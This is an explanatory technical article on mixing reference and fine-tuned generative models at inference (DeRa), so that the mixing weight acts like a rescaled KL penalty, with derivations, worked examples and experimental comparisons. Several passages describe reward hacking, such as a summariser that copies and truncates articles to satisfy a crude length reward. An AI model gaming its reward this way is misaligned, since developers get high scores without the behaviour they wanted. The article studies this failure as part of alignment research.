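# Mixing base and fine-tuned generative models at inference to control alignment strength

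## The two models and the KL penalty between them

A generative model produces text, images or other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. Most such models are trained in at least two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of data. During fine-tuning, its developers train it towards the outputs people want, such as answers that follow an instruction or pictures with the right number of objects. Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. The new model has a fixed amount of fine-tuning, but anyone who still has the earlier model can combine the two during generation and adjust that amount with a single number, without further training.

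Mixing the two models at inference is appealing because developers otherwise rely on a setting they have to choose before training. RL fine-tuning often includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, and the weight of that penalty, the KL coefficient β, has a large effect on how strong the fine-tuning is. Developers discover a bad value only when they look at the outputs after the run. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy as manual tuning or a grid search, which can waste a lot of computation because testing six values takes six training runs. Some implementations adjust β during training to reach a target amount of departure, but developers still have to choose the target.

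*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes training once, with KL coefficient β, and testing different penalty strengths at generation time. The mixing weight λ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned model. Under assumptions that real models meet only approximately, a mixture with weight λ behaves like a model trained with an effective KL coefficient of β/λ. If β is 0.1, λ = 2 gives an effective coefficient of 0.05, and λ = 0.5 gives 0.2.

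### Reference model, aligned model, reward

The old model in such a pair is called the reference model, and the new one is called the aligned model. "Aligned" means only that the model was trained on a reward or on preference data, which doesn't guarantee that it behaves well. For language models, the reference is often a pretrained model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on demonstrations of good responses.

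Many pipelines have more stages than that, and the right reference depends on the stage. In the *WildTrace* (2026) experiments with the open Olmo 3 language models, preference training starts from the SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), and RL starts from the preference-trained checkpoint. The reference for the RL checkpoint is therefore the preference-trained one. If the RL checkpoint is paired with the pretrained model instead, lowering λ weakens the effects of all three training stages at once, and no single β describes all three.

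The training signal is a reward r(x, y), a number for each response y to a prompt x. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) considers three sources for it: a reward model, which is a network trained on human choices between pairs of responses; a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the key; and another language model acting as judge. The paper groups all three as proxy rewards because each only approximates what the developers want.

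### KL divergence and the objective

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and the sum runs over all possible responses. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under π than under π_ref.

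For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, one polite and one curt. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has raised the polite answer to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. If training had raised the polite answer to 0.99, the divergence would be 0.637. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them in the first case gives 0.511. The divergence is an average over the outputs of the model in training, so the penalty is largest for outputs that are now common but that the reference model hardly ever produced. If the model in training can produce an output to which the reference model gave probability zero, the divergence is infinite.

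The objective is expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

Suppose the polite answer earns a reward of 1 and the curt one 0. Raising the probability of the polite answer from 0.5 to 0.9 then adds 0.4 to the expected reward. With β = 0.1 the penalty for this change is 0.037, and raising the probability further keeps improving the objective until the answer is polite practically every time. With β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, and the optimal probability is only about 0.62. β is measured in units of reward per unit of divergence, so its value means little without the scale of the rewards. If developers multiply every reward by ten, they must also multiply β by ten to get the same model.

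In practice, language-model training estimates the penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) as β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates with each token. Image and protein generators can use the same objective. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interpret the reference distribution as keeping designs natural and the reward as making them useful.

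The objective has an exact optimum with a short formula, but computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so developers use algorithms that approximate it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current model, uses an extra network, the value model, to estimate how much better than expected each one did, and clips the updates so that the model changes only a little at a time. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model and instead compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and fits the model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, again with a β. Clipping limits how far each step moves the model from a recent version of itself, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from a reference model that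 is normally fixed.

### Too much penalty and too little

When β is too large, the aligned model stays so close to the reference model that training has little visible effect. When β is too small, the model drifts too far and may engage in reward hacking, scoring high on the measured reward while failing at what its developers wanted the reward to measure. Liu and colleagues tested this with a deliberately crude reward for a summarisation model, based only on length, which gave 0 to a summary within the permitted range and −1 to any other. A model can get the full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right point. Summary quality fell as the length reward rose. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, in which people's ratings of summaries first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the SFT model.

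In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for correct composition, meaning the right number of objects in the right colours and places. Accuracy on GenEval, an automatic test of composition, rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the KL penalty, but image quality fell much further without it. The DeQA quality score was 4.07 for the original model, 4.01 for the model trained with the penalty, and 2.77 for the model trained without it. When the reward was instead a model of human preference, leaving out the penalty did not hurt image quality, but the pictures converged on one style and different random seeds gave almost the same image. A check on quality scores would have missed this collapse. The penalty also made training take longer.

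Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is worth its drawbacks. Ackermann and colleagues object that it slows training and limits how much the model can learn, and they note that recent developers have dropped it for rule-based rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, reports that removing the penalty permitted freer updates without destabilising training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open language model, varies the penalty's strength by domain and uses a weak penalty or none for mathematics. However, in an ablation with an image generator and several rewards at once, *Flow-DPPO* (2026) found that a small β of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking and gave a better final benchmark score than no penalty. These results are consistent if the need for a penalty depends on the quality of the reward. A rule that checks a final answer leaves less room for exploitation than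 a learned reward model does, and Ackermann and colleagues consider dropping the penalty risky when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

If an aligned model was trained without a KL penalty, one can still mix it with its reference model. But there is no β to divide by λ, so one can no longer claim that the mixture imitates a model retrained at another strength.

### What the models put out

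To mix two models during generation one has to know what they produce at each step, and this depends on the kind of generator.

For each position in the text, a language model produces one number, called a logit, per token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

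A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using a network to estimate the noise in its input at each step. Ho and Salimans explain in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that this estimate is, up to a negative scale factor, an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. The score points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy image increases its probability fastest. They also caution that a neural network's output need not be the gradient of any density, so formulas that treat it as a score are only approximate.

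A flow model also turns noise into data, but it learns a velocity. In the version that Flow-GRPO uses, a straight line connects a data sample x₀ to a noise sample x₁, and the points along it are x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities back to data. For a given point and time, a linear formula converts the velocity into a score.

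Logits and scores are convenient to mix because both come from logarithms. Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, and scores are gradients of a log density, so a weighted sum of either corresponds to a product of the underlying distributions, each raised to the power of its weight.

### An older habit: classifier-free guidance

Users of image generators have mixed two outputs for years, for a different purpose. In classifier-free guidance, the method that Ho and Salimans introduced, a single network learns to denoise images both with a label that describes them and, on a random share of the training examples, without it. During generation the sampler runs the network both ways at every step and combines the two noise estimates:

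ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(with label) − w · ε(without label)

Writing λ for 1 + w turns this into λ · ε(with label) + (1 − λ) · ε(without label), the form that *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) also uses. Substituting "aligned model" for "with label" and "reference model" for "without label" gives the formula for mixing two checkpoints. When w is above 0, the sampler extrapolates beyond the labelled estimate, away from the unlabelled one, which exaggerates the label's effect.

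Guidance produces images that match the label better and look better individually, but are less varied. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three clusters of points, one per class. As the guidance strength rises, each class's samples move away from the other two classes and concentrate in a smaller region. Extrapolating past an aligned model involves the same tradeoff but is riskier. In guidance, both estimates come from a single network and differ only because of the label, whereas two checkpoints differ in everything that fine-tuning changed, including unwanted changes, and a λ above 1 amplifies all of these differences.

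### The decisions a user faces

Somebody with two checkpoints and a wish to adjust the strength of the fine-tuning has five things to settle, in this order.

1. Whether the checkpoints form a usable pair. The aligned model should have started from the reference model and trained under a KL penalty with a known β. To mix logits, the two must also share a vocabulary.
2. What to mix. Mixing logits or denoising outputs means running both models at every step, which by Liu and colleagues' reckoning doubles time and memory for a language model. Mixing the weights themselves yields one model at the ordinary cost, though they measured some loss of performance.
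3. Which way to move λ. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate and weaken the fine-tuning, which is the remedy for a β that was too small. Values above 1 extrapolate and strengthen it. For diffusion models, *DeRaDiff* (2026) gives interpolation as the more stable choice.
4. How far to go. The formula has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues tried λ as high as 10 and saw text lose coherence at high settings.
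5. How to check the result. The training reward will not do by itself, as the two Flow-GRPO runs with equal GenEval scores show. A user needs held-out prompts, a measure of quality that played no part in training, some look at diversity and, where the budget allows, a model retrained at β/λ for comparison.

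## Why the mixing weight acts as a KL coefficient

Mixing at weight λ imitates training at β/λ because the RL objective has an exact optimum with a simple form. For a prompt x, the model that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z_β(x)

In this distribution, each response's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by Z_β(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, an extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to the others by about 2.7. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 7.4.

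*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to information theory papers by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the KL-penalised reward to train GPT-2 on human judgments. In one experiment they replaced the human judges with a sentiment classifier, so they knew the reward exactly and could compare their trained models with the analytic optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, mixing at λ = 2 counts the same evidence twice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward, a step that mixing also depends on.

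### The derivation

The proof that this model is optimal is short. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging gives r = β log(π*_β/π_ref) + β log Z_β. If we substitute this for r in the objective, π_ref cancels, and for any model π

E[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z_β − β · KL(π ‖ π*_β)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*_β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this argument, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves the identity for bounded rewards. The identity also implies that a model falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*_β.

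The result about λ takes four more steps, which Liu and colleagues set out for language models.

1. Solve the optimum at β for the scaled reward: r/β = log( π*_β/π_ref ) + log Z_β.
2. Write down the optimum at β/λ. Dividing β by λ multiplies the exponent by λ, so π*_{β/λ} is proportional to π_ref · [ exp(r/β) ]^λ.
3. Replace exp(r/β) using step 1. The expression becomes π_ref · ( π*_β/π_ref )^λ · Z_β^λ.
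4. Drop Z_β^λ, which is the same for every response to the prompt and so disappears when the probabilities are normalised.

What remains is the geometric mixture of the two models:

π*_{β/λ}(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) · π*_β(y | x)^λ / N_λ(x)

Here N_λ(x) is the new normalising constant. The reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so a user can change the alignment strength without a reward model or preference data. β is needed only to identify which retrained model the mixture should equal. For text, N_λ(x) is a sum over far too many whole responses to compute, so language-model methods mix one token at a time, which is only approximate.

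### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by the exponential of the answer's reward gives 0.5, 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing these by their sum, 2.326, gives the aligned model probabilities of 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318.

Mixing at λ = 2 means squaring each aligned probability and dividing by the reference probability. Calculated from unrounded values, the results are 0.092, 0.546 and 1.009, which normalise to 0.056, 0.332 and 0.612. Solving the objective again with β = 0.5 gives products of 0.5, 2.956 and 5.460, which normalise to the same probabilities.

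| λ | Effective KL coefficient | Probabilities of the three answers | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.349, 0.461, 0.190 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.215, 0.467, 0.318 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.056, 0.332, 0.612 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.000, 0.026, 0.974 | 1.97 | 2.14 |

The middle answer's probability rises with λ and then falls. An answer's probability rises while its reward is above the average reward at that λ, and here the average passes the middle answer's reward of 1 a little before λ = 1. Extrapolation can therefore make an answer less likely even though training made it more likely.

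### How fast reward and divergence grow

Let M(λ) be the sum over responses of π_ref · exp(λr/β). The derivative of log M(λ) with respect to λ is the mean of r/β under the mixture, and the second derivative is the variance of r/β. The mean reward is β times the first derivative, so

d E[ r ] / dλ = Var(r)/β

The KL divergence from the reference is λ · E[ r/β ] − log M(λ). When we differentiate it, the two terms in E[ r/β ] cancel, which leaves

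d KL / dλ = λ · Var(r/β)

Both variances are for a single prompt, under the mixture at the current λ. In the example, the variance at λ = 1 is 0.52, so moving to λ = 1.1 adds about 0.05 to both the expected reward and the divergence. For positive λ, both rates are positive unless every response the model can give earns the same reward, in which case they are zero. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise proves that the divergence falls strictly as the coefficient rises. It also shows that the optimum never gives probability to an action that the base policy excludes. Increasing λ can therefore only concentrate the mixture on the best response that the reference model could already produce.

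Dividing the rate at which reward increases by the rate at which divergence increases gives β/λ, the effective KL coefficient again. This is the reward gained per unit of divergence for a small increase in λ. In the example, it is 0.5 at λ = 2, half its value at λ = 1. Going from λ = 0 to 1 raised the reward by 0.50 and the divergence by 0.26, while going from 1 to 2 raised the reward by 0.45 and the divergence by 0.67.

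Bai and colleagues observed in 2022 that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RL training, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left as an open puzzle. Close to the reference, the variance is nearly constant, so the reward gain is about λ · Var(r)/β and the divergence is about λ² · Var(r)/(2β²). Eliminating λ gives a gain of about √(2 · Var(r) · KL). For λ = 1 in the example, this formula gives 0.48, while the true gain is 0.50. The rates therefore explain the pattern among exact optima near the reference, although a training run need not pass through those optima.

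Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the correspondence in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, using a problem small enough to have a known answer. Their reference flow model generated single numbers from two clusters, with 70% of the samples around −2.5 and 30% around 2.5. The reward was 0.1 times the number, and they fine-tuned by policy gradient with β = 0.3. By the formula, the right-hand cluster should hold about 70% of the samples at λ = 1 and 93% at λ = 2. They report that the mixed samples closely matched the theoretical curves at each weight they tried. This is good evidence for the algebra and for their sampler, but training easily reaches the optimum on a one-dimensional problem with a linear reward.

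### Which reward does λ rescale?

Step 1 of the derivation assumes that the aligned model is the optimum for the training reward, but real training does not reach that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences from the reference. The objective has only one optimum, so at least some of those models had missed it.

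The mixture still has an exact interpretation. Take any aligned model π_θ that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference, and define its implicit reward as

r̂(x, y) = β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Multiplying π_ref by exp(r̂/β) gives back π_θ, which already sums to 1. So π_θ is the exact optimum for r̂ at coefficient β, whatever procedure produced it, and the mixture at λ is the exact optimum for r̂ at β/λ. How closely r̂ matches the reward the developers used remains an open question. The two need not be equal, since rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt have the same optimal model, as Rafailov and colleagues show. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every such class of equivalent rewards contains one that a model can express as this log ratio. DPO uses that fact to train the implicit reward directly on pairs of responses.

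Any other difference between the two rewards is a training error, and λ multiplies it along with the rest of the implicit reward. Suppose that training in the three-answer example stops at probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. This model scores 0.821 on the objective, and the optimum is 0.844, so a developer would probably call the run a success. But its implicit rewards, measured from the first answer, are 0, 0.63 and 1.43, where the training rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Mixing at λ = 2 then gives probabilities of 0.137, 0.386 and 0.477. In a properly retrained model, the best answer would have a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.48, and the worst answer would be less than half as likely as it is here.

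In this case the extrapolated model is too weak. If training had instead accidentally made some bad response more likely, λ = 2 would square the factor of increase. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in a million samples and the aligned model gives it once in a thousand. At λ = 1 the response is hardly noticeable. At λ = 2 its unnormalised weight is (10⁻³)²/10⁻⁶ = 1, so if the two models agree about everything else, it makes up about half of the output.

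### Early stopping and training without a penalty

Many developers limit a model's KL divergence from the reference by stopping training once it reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping this way. We can look for the β whose optimum has the same divergence as the stopped model, but calling it the model's β is reasonable only if the model gets nearly as much reward as that optimum.

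*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise. For a given KL limit, the model with the highest expected reward is the optimum for some coefficient β. Any other model within the limit whose expected reward is at most ε lower has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from that optimum. A model with close to the highest reward for its KL limit therefore has an approximate β, even if nobody used one in training. The bound is looser when β is small. For a reward shortfall of 0.05, it is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.1.

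Best-of-N sampling has no β. It draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Yang and colleagues prove that its results still approach the KL-constrained optimum as responses get longer, if tokens are independent and the reward adds up over tokens. In their example, which used sequences of ten symbols from an alphabet of three, choosing the best of about three samples gave symbol frequencies close to the optimum. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the theory to sequences whose tokens depend on earlier ones. It shows that the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the optimum, divided by the length, goes to zero, although the total divergence over a long response may still be large.

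RL without a penalty has no comparable guarantee. With β = 0, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or shares it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it is a fault of the objective, which would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. Interpolating with the reference would not repair a fully collapsed model, because any response with zero probability under the aligned model also has zero probability in the geometric mixture for every λ above 0. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, so the other responses keep some probability and interpolation can make them more likely again. The implicit reward of such a model depends on the optimiser and the stopping time as well as on the training reward. λ still sets a relative strength, and a value of 0.5 halves every log ratio.

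### GRPO has a different optimum

GRPO, the algorithm that compares each response with others in a group, includes a KL penalty, so one might expect the result to hold for it. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that it does not. They looked for stationary policies, which are models that the algorithm would leave unchanged, and ignored clipping. Every response with positive probability under such a policy satisfies

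π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / ( 1 − a(y)/β )

where a(y) is the expected normalised advantage of the response minus the model's average advantage. The usual exponential factor has become 1/(1 − u), with u = a/β. For small u the two nearly agree. At u = 0.9, though, the GRPO factor is 10 and the exponential is 2.5, and at u = −5 they are 0.17 and 0.007, so a GRPO model keeps much more probability on poor responses.

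The difference arises because GRPO's penalty estimate is correct on average when the samples come from the current model, but its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation within the group. For large groups, this makes the effective coefficient β times the standard deviation of the reward, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain, so the penalty's weight is not constant even without mixing.

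Vojnovic and Yun's closed form for a question with two answers shows how this affects mixing. Take groups of two responses, a reference that gives each answer 0.5, one answer that always scores higher, and β = 0.04, which they mention as the default in a popular training library. The trained model then gives the better answer a probability of 0.980. Retraining at β = 0.02 would raise this to 0.990, whereas mixing at λ = 2 raises it to 0.9996, which makes the other answer about 25 times rarer than retraining would. Interpolating at λ = 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.876, whereas retraining at β = 0.08 would lower it only to 0.962. In this case, the mixing weight has a stronger effect in both directions than the β/λ rule predicts.

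Vojnovic and Yun describe two changes that are both needed to restore the usual form. Developers can weight each penalty term by the ratio of the new to the old probability, which turns the penalty into the ordinary KL divergence, and they can stop dividing rewards by the standard deviation. Correcting only the penalty brings back the exponential form, but the advantages in the exponent still depend on the model itself. Quoting an effective coefficient for a GRPO model therefore requires knowing which version of the algorithm trained the model.

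### When the mixture does not exist

For λ between 0 and 1, two distributions that cover the same outputs always have a geometric mixture. For λ above 1, the mixture may not exist, because its formula divides by a power of the reference probability, which can make the total infinite.

Gaussian distributions show where the limit lies. The log density of a Gaussian falls off with the square of the distance from its mean, at a rate proportional to the precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The geometric mixture adds the log densities with weights 1 − λ and λ, so its precision is

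(1 − λ)/σ²_ref + λ/σ²_aligned

If the aligned variance is twice the reference variance, the mixture's precision is (1 − λ/2)/σ²_ref. Its variance is 4 times the reference variance at λ = 1.5 and 20 times at λ = 1.9. At λ = 2 the precision is zero and the mixture cannot be normalised. In general, if the aligned Gaussian is wider than the reference, λ must stay below σ²_aligned/(σ²_aligned − σ²_ref). Otherwise, λ has no upper limit.

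The implicit reward here grows with the square of the distance from the mean, as fast as the reference's log density falls. At half the original β, the reward outweighs the penalty no matter how far the model moves from the mean, so the retrained model does not exist either. This cannot happen if every reward lies between −B and B, because the normalising constant for the optimum at β/λ then lies between exp(−λB/β) and exp(λB/β). A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many possible responses, so its normalising sum is also finite, as long as the reference gives none of them zero probability.

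A failure of this kind would be hard to see in image generators, which work with continuous values. In the diffusion models that *DeRaDiff* treats, each denoising step draws from a Gaussian whose variance comes from the noise schedule, so it is the same for both models. The weighted precisions then sum to the original precision at any λ, and only the mean changes, to (1 − λ) times the reference mean plus λ times the aligned mean. Every step is therefore well defined, and the sampler will return an image at λ = 2 even if the two models' final distributions have no geometric mixture at that λ. When the mixture does exist, mixing step by step may still not sample from it.

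## Mixing next-token logits in language models

Because nobody can compute the exact geometric mixture over whole responses, Liu and colleagues mix the two models' next-token probabilities instead. They call the procedure decoding-time realignment, or DeRa:

1. Load the reference model and the aligned model, and choose λ.
2. Run both models on the same text, meaning the prompt and the response so far. Each model returns one logit per token in the vocabulary.
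3. For every token, add λ times the aligned model's logit to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logit.
4. Apply softmax to the sums and sample one token.
5. Append that token to the text and go back to step 2, until the sampled token ends the response.

Step 4 produces the geometric mixture of the two next-token distributions. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

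| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Aligned model | 2, 2, −1 | 0.488, 0.488, 0.024 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 2, 1.5, −0.5 | 0.592, 0.359, 0.049 |
| Mixture, λ = 2 | 2, 3, −2 | 0.268, 0.727, 0.005 |

Fine-tuning raised the second token's logit by 1 and lowered the third token's by 1. Setting λ to 2 doubles both changes, and setting it to 0.5 halves them. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would fail for extrapolation, because at λ = 2 the third token's probability would be 2 × 0.024 − 0.090 = −0.042.

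λ is easy to confuse with temperature, the usual setting for making output more or less random. Temperature rescales all of a model's logits, whereas λ rescales only the difference between two models. Where the two models agree about the next token, the mixture agrees with them at every λ. The two settings can work together: in one demonstration, Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

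The two models must share a vocabulary so that each position in the list of logits refers to the same token in both. Running both models roughly doubles time and memory, but it allows λ to differ between users, tasks or prompts. Liu and colleagues compressed the weights of their 7-billion-parameter models to 4 bits to save memory. They also extend the formula to several aligned models that share a reference but were trained on different rewards, which requires running another model for each extra reward. Each aligned model gets its own weight, and the reference gets 1 minus the sum of those weights.

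### What token-by-token mixing leaves out

DeRa does not sample from the mixture over whole responses that the β/λ rule describes. Suppose a model can give three responses, A, B1 and B2, where A is a single token and the other two begin with the token B.

| Response | Reference | Aligned | Exact mixture, λ = 2 | DeRa, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
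| B2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both models give A and B equal probability as the first token, so DeRa does too, whatever λ is. After B, it correctly gives the ending 1 a probability of 0.99. But its first-token probabilities are wrong, because the exact mixture gives B a probability of 0.62.

The difference comes from the KL penalty. In the aligned model, starting with B earns an average implicit reward 0.368β higher than starting with A, but departing from the reference model at the second token adds a penalty of 0.368β, so B is no better than A overall. Retraining at β/2 would halve the penalty for any given departure from the reference. This would put B ahead by 0.247β, and the retrained model would start with B more often. DeRa cannot make this adjustment because the aligned model's first-token probabilities still reflect the original penalty.

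In general, the exact mixture gives a next token a a probability proportional to

π_ref(a)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(a)^λ · M_λ(a)

where M_λ(a) is a sum over every way the response could continue after a. Each continuation contributes its reference probability to the power 1 − λ times its aligned probability to the power λ. DeRa leaves this factor out. The factor equals 1 if the two models agree about everything that follows a. If they disagree, it is greater than 1 for λ above 1 and less than 1 for λ between 0 and 1. (Its logarithm is λ − 1 times the Rényi divergence of order λ, a relative of the KL divergence.) So when DeRa extrapolates, it gives too little probability to tokens that lead to disagreement between the models, and when it interpolates, it gives them too much.

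The error is usually much smaller for interpolation. In the example, the exact probability of A is 0.53 at λ = 0.5, 0.10 at λ = 5 and less than 0.01 at λ = 10, while DeRa gives 0.50 in all three cases. Token-by-token mixing is exact for one-token answers and whenever M_λ is the same for every possible next token.

### Correcting the approximation

Computing M_λ in advance is impractical, but a user can account for it afterwards. At each step, DeRa divides the products π_ref^(1−λ) · π_aligned^λ by their sum over the vocabulary to get probabilities. Multiplying these sums along a finished response gives an importance weight, which is proportional to the exact mixture's probability for that response divided by DeRa's. In the example, A has a weight of 1, and both responses that start with B have a weight of 1.64. If DeRa produces A half the time, reweighting lowers its share to 1/2.64, or 0.38,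 which is the exact mixture's probability for A.

With long responses, however, a few samples soon carry almost all the weight. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, cite a result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one that generates the samples. They use sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights responses while they are still incomplete. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes the same general scheme for a different target. Applied to a mixture of two models, it would work as follows:

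1. Start several copies of the response, called particles, and extend each by one token sampled from DeRa's mixture.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by the sum from that step.
3. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the current ones, with probability proportional to weight, and make the weights equal again.

The usual measure of how uneven the weights are is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Ten particles with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10, and it falls to about 1 when a single particle dominates. As the number of particles grows, the output converges to the exact mixture. Resampling makes the particles less diverse, however, since several may be copies of the same particle.

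In a small experiment on GPT-2, Chan and colleagues show that multiplying distributions token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. They combined the model's distributions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who are both. Token-by-token multiplication gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy.", since a generic first word is likely after either prompt. Whole-completion multiplication favoured answers such as "Carl Sagan." They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The whole-completion scores correlated strongly with these scores (0.958), while the token-by-token scores showed no significant correlation (0.090).

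In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues used ten particles to combine either two prompts for one model or two different models, on tasks such as writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems. When they multiplied the distributions, closer approximations to the exact product mostly came with higher accuracy. This suggests the correction can be worth the extra computation, which for ten particles and two models brings the total to roughly that of twenty ordinary generations per answer.

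These results don't carry over directly to alignment strength. Chan and colleagues gave both distributions positive weights, whereas extrapolating to λ above 1 gives the reference a negative weight of 1 − λ. Their algorithm accepts any non-negative combination with a finite sum, so it covers this case as long as the reference never assigns zero probability. But the importance weights would then vary more, and the method would need more particles in the range where DeRa's error is largest.

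### DeRa against retrained models

Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with retrained models on two summarisation tasks. In the simpler one, they fine-tuned the language model T5-small on news summaries, then trained it by PPO at β = 0.1 with the crude length reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. As λ rose, the length reward rose similarly for DeRa and for models retrained at β/λ, and their summaries had similar length distributions. Summary quality fell for both, so in this case DeRa reproduced the reward hacking as well as the gain in reward.

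The second task, summarising Reddit posts, was closer to real alignment work. Liu and colleagues trained the larger T5-Large using a reward model fitted to human preferences and β = 0.1. They tested DeRa with λ at 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalty coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained models at those coefficients for comparison. PaLM 2, a large language model, judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 test posts, with each pair shown in random order. DeRa's win rates followed those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. Both methods produced better summaries at some coefficients below 0.1, so the original penalty was too strong. When they repeated the experiment with models trained by DPO, DeRa's results instead favoured a stronger penalty.

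In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report a less favourable result from a different measure. For pairs of summaries that people had already compared, they checked how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. DeRa and the retrained models were close at small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. Liu and colleagues consider this unsurprising because they expect the approximation to fail in extrapolation. Both findings can be right, since a judge evaluates only what a model writes, whereas this measure also depends on the probabilities of text that the model might never write. DeRa can therefore be good enough for ranking values of β without reproducing the retrained distribution. Summaries are also short, so token-by-token errors have fewer steps over which to accumulate.

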